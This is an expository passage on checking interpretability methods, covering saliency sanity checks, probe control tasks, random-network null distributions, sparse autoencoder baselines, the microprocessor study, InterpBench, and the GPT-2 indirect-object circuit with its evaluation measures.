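In most photographs the main object has the clearest edges, and a trained network should also respond to that object. A correct map may therefore look like an edge map, and this resemblance counts against the method in the weight test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the test's results depend on the images. They built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from a random network's maps. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

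This result shows that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights, since an edge detector would have highlighted both objects in both networks. For the X-ray, however, the map still does not distinguish a trained network from a random one. People who use saliency maps mostly have images like the X-ray, and they do not know in advance which region the network relies on.

Alexander Binder and colleagues raised two other objections in 2023. First, randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. Units there with large activations will probably still have a large effect on the output, so even a faithful map should change only partly. Second, the test rewards noise: a method that drew a fresh random pattern every time would get a perfect score, because its maps would never resemble each other. Binder's team concluded that the test should not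 be used to rank methods. That seems right, and Adebayo and colleagues had offered the test only as a way to rule methods out for particular tasks.

Other researchers have nevertheless treated passing the test as enough to show that an explanation is reliable. *SUNY* (2023) introduces a visual explanation method and uses the test to decide whether an explanation is "reliable". *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed when the weights did, and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This doesn't follow, because the maps could depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which extends both tests to networks that locate objects, makes the more modest claim that they are a way to assess the scope of a method.

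### Control tasks for probes

John Hewitt and Percy Liang called their random-label control for probes a control task. If the real task is to identify each word's part of speech, the control task gives each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "run" might always belong to class 7. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which.

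Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a large probe might score 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, a selectivity of 5 points. A simpler probe might score 96% and 71%, a selectivity of 25 points. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate but gives much better evidence about the activations, because it could not have reached 96% by memorisation alone.

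A probe could have high selectivity even if the network learned nothing about grammar. Even in a random network, each word has its own consistent list of activations, which may be enough for a simple probe to predict the part of speech. Testing for this requires keeping the real labels and randomising the network's weights.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Standard analyses of the time found parts of its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If 5% of inactive volumes pass the test by luck, a scan with 10,000 of them will appear to show 500 active ones. Statisticians already knew how to correct for this by requiring stronger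 evidence when they run more tests, but the standard analyses did not include the correction.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem, and that it is harder to fix there. They call a system a dead salmon if it contains no relevant mechanism but a full analysis of it still produces an explanation. Their example is BERT, a language model, with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and searched its layers for activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found many at the usual 5% significance threshold. As with the original salmon, correcting for the number of tests would remove these findings.

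The harder case was a probe that predicted sentiment better than chance from the same random network's activations. A random network still turns "wonderful" and "awful" into different activations, and a probe can learn from examples which is which, so the result is not luck and no statistical correction will remove it. The activations contain information about sentiment, but it did not come from training the network. Comparing the probe's accuracy with chance therefore cannot show whether a network learned about sentiment in training.

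### A null distribution from twenty random copies

A better comparison asks how high the same method would score on networks that have learned nothing. The scores of many such networks form a null distribution, the range of results to expect if the trained network were no different from a random one. In this invented example, a probe for sentiment is 81% accurate on a trained network. The researcher randomises the network's weights twenty times, trains a new probe each time and gets these accuracies in per cent:

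70, 71, 71, 72, 72, 73, 73, 73, 74, 74, 74, 74, 75, 75, 75, 76, 76, 77, 77, 78

Méloux and colleagues compute the p-value as

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random copies that score at least as high as the trained network}\}}{B+1}$$

where $B$ is the number of random copies. No copy reaches 81%, so $\hat p=1/21\approx0.048$. If the trained network were just another random draw, all 21 networks would be equally likely to come first, and the trained one would do so about once in 21 times. The researcher may conclude, at the usual 5% threshold, that training made sentiment easier to read from the activations. If the trained network had scored 77%, three copies would have matched or beaten it and $\hat p$ would have been 4/21, or 0.19, which is no good evidence of a difference.

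Comparing the trained network with the random copies also reduces the effect attributed to training from 31 points to 7. The probe's accuracy is 81% on the trained network, while chance is 50% and the random copies average 74%.

Twenty random copies are barely enough for one test. A researcher who probes all twelve layers of a network and reports the best one makes the error shown in the salmon study on a smaller scale, by running many tests without correcting for them. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.004. The smallest possible p-value with $B$ random copies is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching the new threshold takes at least 239 copies.

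Méloux and colleagues ran the sentiment test on BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model beat chance by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

They also re-examined a claim that language models contain a map of the world. A simple probe can predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations for their names. In Pythia-160m, a small public language model, the probe explained about 45% of the variation from the embeddings alone, which are the lists of numbers the model assigns to each token before any layer has processed it. When the team kept the trained embeddings and randomised all the layers above them, the figure fell only to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the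 improvement was very reliable. It was about 25 standard deviations in the final layers because the random copies hardly varied.

The last experiment used a different null from the sentiment test. Randomising the whole network tests whether training contributed anything, whereas randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything to them. Researchers can also randomise one block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy of the network. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state which null they used, except in exploratory work, which is meant to find hypotheses rather than test them.

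### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features, too many for people to check by hand. Researchers therefore use automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a unit from texts that activate it, and a second model uses the description to predict where else the unit will be active. A good prediction counts as evidence that the unit has a clear meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found that autoencoder features consistently scored higher than simpler baselines, especially in early layers. That year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the scores differed clearly between a trained one-layer transformer and one with random weights.

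*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders trained on randomised versions of the same models. The randomised versions scored relatively low for the smallest model, but the separation nearly disappeared for larger models, and for the largest the scores of the randomised and trained versions overlapped.

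The team also ran a control that should fail completely, feeding the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so that the same word got a different vector every time it appeared. Scores fell almost to chance. This shows that the measure can detect the absence of structure, so the random transformers must have had some structure.

One source may be language itself. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so the input to a transformer may already be a sparse combination of features, $x=\sum_j z_j d_j$, where only a few of the coefficients $z_j$ are nonzero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

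$$Wx=\sum_j z_j\,(Wd_j)$$

The directions have changed but the coefficients are the same, so an autoencoder can look for them just as well as before. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks might even make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more. In board games, where useful concepts may not be sparse, researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

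Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the random models, units tended to respond to a single token or very few. In the trained model, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. A unit that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and predict, so it gets a high interpretability score even though it reveals almost nothing about what the network learned.

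Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on a Pythia model with a billion parameters in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Automated interpretability again separated the trained and random models only slightly, but the trained model scored better by a significant margin on most of the measures that use labelled concepts. The random model scored better on one measure, which tests how much an intervention on the autoencoder's units affects a probe's accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues warn that this comparison may mislead, because the probes for the random model were much less accurate to begin with.

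### Random autoencoders on a trained model

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomise part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a public model from Google. In one baseline, they froze the decoder, which holds the feature directions, at random values. In another, they froze the encoder, which determines when each unit is active. In a third, called the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

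The baselines scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a single unit had to identify a concept. When researchers used the units to edit a fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing other facts about the city, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

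However, the soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations is nearly at right angles to any given feature, and a 37-degree turn can raise its similarity to that feature from about 0 to 0.6. The fully frozen baselines did worse on two of the tests. They explained about 60% of the variation in the activations, against 85% for a trained autoencoder, and scored roughly 0.6 for editing facts. But at one setting, a single unit identified a concept as well with a frozen decoder as in a trained autoencoder (0.70 for both). With more than 70,000 units, some will match almost any concept by chance.

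As a positive control, Korznikov and colleagues also trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations, which combined 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Some features were much more common than others. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The comparison with random baselines could not have shown this, because nobody knows the true features of Gemma. The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

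### Rival explanations with the same score

A method can separate trained networks from random ones and still give the wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, which both copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so if one unit is deleted, the network still works perfectly through the other. One researcher could report that A is the circuit responsible for the behaviour and another that B is, and both would have a perfect score. Nobody could choose between the two explanations by comparing the network with random ones. Preferring the simpler explanation would not help either, because the two are equally simple.

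An intervention can settle this case. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the real network output 1, but the explanation that uses only B wrongly predicts 0. The same test on B refutes the explanation that uses only A, leaving only the explanation that includes both units. Méloux and colleagues chose this intervention knowing that there were two pathways. In a large network, the backup pathways may operate only on some inputs, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would reveal them.

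## A microprocessor, networks with known programs, and the meaning of understanding

Random networks serve as negative controls. For a positive control, researchers need a system whose workings they already know. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard analyses of neuroscience to a computer chip, which engineers understand completely, and concluded that the results would not have taught anyone how the chip works. Many neuroscientists had hoped that much larger recordings of the brain, with better software to analyse them, would show how it processes information.

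### A chip running Donkey Kong

The MOS 6502 ran the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari VCS games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between its transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. They used this to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation for ten seconds each, and treated the games as if they were three behaviours of an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so each behaviour was just the game starting up.

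Engineers describe the chip at several levels. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip), and then reads the next. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would produce anything close to this description.

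In a lesion study, a neuroscientist looks for abilities that disappear when part of a brain stops working, much as an interpretability researcher does with ablation. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Of about 3,500 transistors, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors that stopped only one game belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, though a researcher who knew nothing about the design might mistake one for a "Donkey Kong transistor." The pattern would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

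Neuroscientists also look for neurons tuned to something, meaning they fire more often when it is present. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a firing and compared each transistor's rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they plotted had a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

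The correlations between transistors were equally hard to interpret. In a sample of 64, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, as if the transistors operated independently, but the number that fired at the same moment varied in a way that independent transistors could not produce. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation. Some neuroscientists take it as a clue to how neurons interact, but in the chip it results from very simple interactions.

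Other analyses came closer. One analysis tested whether past activity in one region helps to predict future activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds results, but it missed the influence in the other direction when the chip ran Pitfall. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but finding them would not reveal that the chip contains adders or follows instructions.

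Most of these findings were real regularities in a working machine, unlike the apparent activity in the dead salmon's brain, so stricter statistics would not have removed them. They did not adequately explain how the chip works because it relies on parts that combine into larger parts, and none of the methods was designed to find that structure.

### What differs between a chip, a brain and a network

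Jonas and Kording acknowledge the objection that brains differ from chips. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor, and the brain evolved without a blueprint. They reply that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and an experimenter can record or change anything in it. They see little reason to expect methods that failed on the chip to do better on a brain.

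That answer is good on noise and size but weaker on where the behaviour is stored. Donkey Kong is a program in a game cartridge, and the chip would use the same transistors to run any other program. No search of the chip could have found a part dedicated to the game. A trained network's program is in its weights, so ablation is more likely to find components that serve one task.

The lesions were also uninformative partly because of the choice of games. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from the lesions if they had controlled the code, for instance by making the chip repeat a single sum. Researchers can do something similar with language models by writing inputs that require one simple operation, such as continuing the repeated sequence in "red green blue red green".

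Networks are also harder to explain than the chip because a network produced by gradient descent may have no satisfying description. The chip had one before anyone applied an analysis method to it, because its designers built it from separate, named parts.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Machine learning researchers can avoid most of these differences by building a transformer whose program they know. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short, readable program into a transformer's weights with no training. One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One layer marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position. The marks and the averages each have their own dimension,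 so a researcher can check whether a probe or a circuit search finds them.

Compiled networks are unnaturally tidy, with mostly zero weights and no overlapping features. Lindner and colleagues therefore trained a compression of each network's activations into fewer dimensions, and the network that counts "x" needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14. They then compressed a network that sorts numbers. It remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compiled network represents the position each number should move to by switching on one of several units, whereas the compressed network seems to represent it by the size of a single value. A small amount of training had changed how the program worked, so the team no longer had an exact description of it to check explanations against. They advise treating success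 on compiled networks as "a minimum bar" for a method.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained ordinary transformers to follow a known program. They assigned each step of the program to particular components and enforced the assignment by swapping activations between texts. For example, the network might run on "xacx" while the components assigned to mark each "x" receive their activations from a run on "aacx". The marks are then 0, 0, 0, 1, and the network should output 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. Training penalises the network for any other output. A second penalty applies if swapping the activations of any unassigned component changes the output. Without this penalty, components outside the intended circuit also influenced the output.

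### Circuit searches with an answer key

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods that search for circuits automatically. One of the methods, ACDC, works backwards from the output and removes each connection if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen amount. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a false one. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods, and its third column gives the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's score on another.

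| Rival method | How it searches | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | Learns which components to switch off | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | Learns which connections to switch off | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching | Estimates each connection's effect from a gradient | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | Smooths the estimate by using several gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |

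In an earlier comparison, which relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, ACDC and the first rival performed about equally. When they were checked against the answer key, they differed clearly. ACDC's advantage over the second rival is statistically significant but too small to matter much, and it has no significant advantage over the last.

The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They trained the networks until they passed every swapping test, and afterwards found that the gradients were very small. This may explain why two of the gradient-based methods did badly, and those methods might do better on a network trained differently.

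The networks resemble naturally trained ones more than compiled networks do. For the program that counts "x", their weights had almost the same distribution as those of a network trained only on the task. After the parts ACDC chose were removed, their accuracy also followed that of naturally trained networks more closely. On most programs, ACDC scored at least as well on the compiled network as on the trained one, so a test that used only compiled networks would overstate ACDC's performance.

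Even these circuits are known only in a limited sense. Training guaranteed that swapping activations outside the circuit would have almost no effect. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values at once, the classifiers' accuracy fell to between 63% and 100%, depending on the program. The network that counts "x" gave no answers within 0.05 of the originals, though 84% were within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such a large intervention pushes activations outside their normal range. That is plausible, but researchers use the same intervention to judge circuits in natural networks, where they don't know the correct circuit and so can't tell whether a poor result is due to the proposed circuit or the test.

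Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which cannot find the right circuit in these networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This seems fair as a rule of thumb, although a method could fail for a reason peculiar to the benchmark, such as the small gradients. Success is harder to extrapolate, because each network is tiny and runs one program, whereas a language model does many things with the same components. The networks also have too few features to need superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them.

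### Five accounts of understanding

Engineers understand the 6502, but there is much less agreement about what it would mean to understand a network. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asked what it would still take to understand artificial networks when scientists already know the wiring, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole training history. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) called mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little consensus on a framework. Researchers mean at least five different things by "understanding", and the chip and the sorting network help to separate them.

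The least demanding is prediction, which requires an explanation to let someone predict what the system will do with inputs that weren't used to construct the explanation. Someone who knows only that the compressed network sorts numbers can predict nearly all its outputs, but not what would happen if an activation in the middle changed. For some purposes this is enough. The philosopher Emily Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world. She argues that an opaque model can help to explain a disease if enough independent evidence connects what the model has learned to the disease.

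Intervention is a stricter standard. Yuri Lazebnik, the biologist whose 2002 essay inspired the chip experiment, proposed that people understand a radio when they can repair a broken one. Pragmatic interpretability researchers mostly look for this kind of evidence, a deliberate change that has the effect the explanation predicted. But intervention can succeed without much insight. After the lesion study, Jonas and Kording could reliably stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games running by disabling a transistor whose purpose they didn't know.

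Recovering the algorithm is closer to what engineers know about the chip. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. For the sorting network, the computational level states the problem of putting numbers in ascending order. The algorithmic level describes the steps and how the network represents the quantities they use. For the list 3, 1, 2, the program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, gets 2, 0 and 1, and uses these counts as the new positions. The implementation level describes the attention heads and weights that carry out the steps. The compiled and compressed networks solve the same problem but represent the positions differently, so a complete account of one would be partly wrong about the other.

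The swapping test is good evidence about an algorithm because it checks the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. But someone who knows the algorithm still may not be able to predict what the system will do. An engineer who can draw every adder in the 6502 still has to run the simulation, or get the game's code and work through it, to find out what will appear on the screen next in Donkey Kong.

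### Compression and the rules of Go

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, add that an explanation has to be short. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Books of advice help, but any short list of rules leaves out many others that together still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that object-recognition networks are more like Go, because the world they learn about is full of arbitrary facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but could not derive this from any general principle.

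Evidence for this kind of understanding would be a short description from which a person could build a working system without training it. Compressing a network into a small file is not enough, because people may still be unable to understand it. Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and that nobody could make sense of the compressed versions. Similarly, the compressed networks in Wilson's argument about generalisation support a guarantee about errors but don't show what the network computes.

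The argument from balloons is weaker than it seems, because a system's contents can be incompressible even when its workings are easy to explain. A telephone directory is incompressible, but anyone can explain how to look up a number in it. Similarly, a few sentences can explain how the induction head handles any repeated word, without listing the words. A language model may contain too many facts to summarise, yet store and retrieve them in a way that can be described briefly. This remains an open question, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may eventually find compact descriptions of trained networks.

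### Knowing how a network learned

Lillicrap and Kording recommend explaining how a network was produced. The code that defines and trains an image classifier takes fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it. It specifies an architecture, a loss and a learning rule, and engineers can adapt all three to new problems, whereas trained weights are useful mainly for the task they already perform. They suggest that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

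Someone can have this kind of understanding and know nothing about the result. The engineers who trained the classifiers that recognised fish by fishermen's fingers could have had every line of the code and still not known that the classifiers relied on the fingers. A student can also learn how the 6502 adds without knowing how its designers arrived at the circuit.

People can also read the recipe without knowing why it works. Ioffe and Szegedy wrote the equations of batch normalisation and gave an explanation of its success that later failed a direct test. Correctly predicting how a change to the data, the architecture or the loss will alter the trained network would be better evidence of understanding. By that standard, the understanding that Lillicrap and Kording attribute to practitioners is real but patchy.

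### A list of explanatory virtues

Two explanations may both do well on one of these accounts and still contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) open *Evaluating Explanations* with such a case, in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that could not both be right. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect criteria from the philosophy of science that they call explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

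To count as mechanistic, an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes and make predictions that could fail. Among explanations that meet these conditions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, success on new data (which they call fruitfulness) and being hard to vary. The physicist David Deutsch illustrates the last with two explanations of winter. In a Greek myth, the goddess Demeter makes the world cold each year while her daughter is in the underworld, but a different goddess with a different grievance would explain winter equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be altered in this way, and it also accounts for the reversed seasons in the southern hemisphere.

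Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula. An explanation $E$ of the observations $\mathbf x$ is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E)=\log P(\mathbf x\mid E)-k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity. Suppose an explanation takes 200 bits to write down and gives the observations a log-probability of −40 bits, so that it scores −240. Adding an exception for some awkward cases costs 30 bits and improves the log-probability to −30. The new score is −260, so the exception is not worth having. The maximum has to be a strict one, though. Replacing Demeter with another goddess whose name is equally long leaves the score unchanged, and under a looser reading the myth could pass.

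Another virtue is co-explanation, which rewards an explanation for connecting observations:

$$\text{CoEx}(E)=\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}$$

For example, suppose an explanation implies that a model will either fail on both of two prompts or succeed on both, with equal probability. If the model fails on both, that outcome had a probability of 1/2 under the explanation. Multiplying the separate probabilities of failing on each prompt would give 1/4. The ratio is 2, or one bit of co-explanation.

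By these criteria, a complete record of a network's computation fails on simplicity and predicts nothing new. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also assess the main methods. Sparse autoencoders make predictions that can fail, and researchers test them on new data. But units with little effect on the model's output can vary freely, and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuits do well at identifying causes and can be refuted by tests, but each usually covers one task, and there is no general law for predicting which circuits a network will contain.

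Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs the most promising method. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some value. For example, running a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 on all 10,000 pairs gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A correct account of the mechanism should allow a shorter proof that covers many pairs at once. If the account is wrong or incomplete, the proof will be longer or the guarantee weaker. The method therefore measures both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

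Ayonrinde and Jaburi assigned the grades themselves, using three levels for each virtue, and other people might grade the methods differently. They also rely on philosophical arguments for the claim that explanations with these virtues are more likely to be true. Researchers could test that claim on networks with known programs. They could collect several rival circuits for each network in InterpBench, rank them by simplicity or by how hard they are to vary, and count how often the true circuit ranks first.

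## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and the tests of a circuit explanation

Researchers who test a method on InterpBench can compare the circuit it finds with one they built themselves. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has no known correct circuit to compare with, so researchers can judge an explanation of it only by experimenting on the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for one of the model's abilities, along with three measures of how good such a proposal is. Other researchers have since tested both the circuit and the measures.

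### Choosing between two names

The ability is called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. The team generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random first names, places and objects, and with the two names in either order.

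A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The team's main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 in a single sentence makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", because $e^{3.56}\approx35$.

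The logit difference ignores every token except the two names. The right name had an average probability of only 49%, since the sentence can also continue with a word like "the" or "a". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model gets only 79.7% of the paper's prompts right, probably because the paper counts success more strictly. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small selects between two names, but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

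### Tracing the answer backwards

Wang's team started from a simple procedure that solves the task: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name. They then looked for heads that carry out these steps.

At each position in the text, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key for each earlier position. The better the match, the more the head attends to that position. It then copies information, called the value, from the positions it attends to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, with both counted from zero.

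In ordinary activation patching, a change to one head also affects every later head, so the result cannot show whether the first head acts on the answer directly or through later heads. The team invented path patching to isolate the direct effect. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Then they replaced one head's output with its output from the second run, but only on the direct route to the final logits. All other heads kept their original outputs. If the logit difference fell, the head was acting directly on the answer.

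Only a few heads near the end of the model had a large effect. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, raised the logit difference. At the end of the sentence, they attended mostly to "Mary" (0.59 on average, out of a total of 1). To check whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the team calculated what each would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these three heads name movers. Two other heads lowered the score of the name they attended to.

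Next, the team patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries to find out what directs their attention. Four heads stood out, and patching them made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The team then repeated the procedure with these four heads as the destination and found earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

| Type of head | Number | Role |
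|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record which word came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
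| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are removed |

The S-inhibition heads could work by passing on the name to avoid or the place where it first appeared. To find out, the team patched in their outputs from sentences with a different name, a different position, or both. The results roughly followed

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

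where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the heads receive the original position and −1 if they receive the opposite one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, −1 for the other name in the sentence and 0 for an unrelated one. With the original name but the opposite position, the formula gives −1.32, and the team measured −0.99. The model then preferred "John", although the heads still had the correct name to avoid. They evidently rely more on a pointer to a position than on the name itself.

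The induction heads also have an unexpected role in this circuit, so knowing what they do on one task was not enough to know their role in another. Given "red green blue red green", an induction head predicts "blue", the word that followed "green" last time. Here its output helps to show where "John" first appeared, though the team did not work out how.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

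To run the circuit alone, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. At first they averaged over ordinary sentences from the task, and removing the induction and duplicate-token heads seemed to do little harm. All those sentences repeat a name, so the averages still contained the information that a name was repeated. The team then averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead, separately for each template.

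Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the whole model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit run alone. $C\setminus K$ is the circuit after the removal of a set of heads $K$. The three measures are then

$$\text{faithfulness gap}=|F(M)-F(C)|$$

$$\text{incompleteness}(K)=|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

$$\text{minimality}(v,K)=|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

A faithful circuit performs like the model. The model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

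The team also built a naive circuit of 13 heads that left out all the backup and negative name movers. It was a worse circuit but scored better on this measure, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, or 97% of it. The omission showed up only when the team removed heads from the model. Removing all three name movers from the full model lowered the logit difference by just 5%, because other heads, which the naive circuit lacks, took over the copying.

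Completeness is meant to catch this. If a circuit is complete, removing any set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the full model should affect them in the same way. With the three name movers removed, the full model still scores about 3.4. If a circuit without backups fell to 0.3, its incompleteness would be the difference, 3.1. Wang's team could not try every $K$, so they tried random sets and whole types of head. The 26-head circuit passed these tests, with a small gap each time, while the naive circuit did badly.

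They then searched for the worst case by choosing heads for $K$ one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09 for the full circuit (87% of the original logit difference) and about as much for the naive one. These sets mixed heads of several types, and the team could not say what they had in common. The paper acknowledges that the circuit failed the strictest version of the team's test.

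The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ changes the circuit's performance. A backup head does little while the name movers are active, so its $K$ has to include them. All 26 heads passed by a lenient threshold, since each changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

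Because $F$ is an average, errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 2 and 5, and the circuit's are 5 and 2, both average 3.5 and the faithfulness gap is zero, although the circuit is wrong by 3 each time. A later review of the work reported that the circuit does not score well on a measure that compares it with the model sentence by sentence.

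Besides its 26 heads, the circuit needs GPT-2's MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. The team left these layers intact throughout. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of those later layers left the model unable to do the task.

### Causal scrubbing

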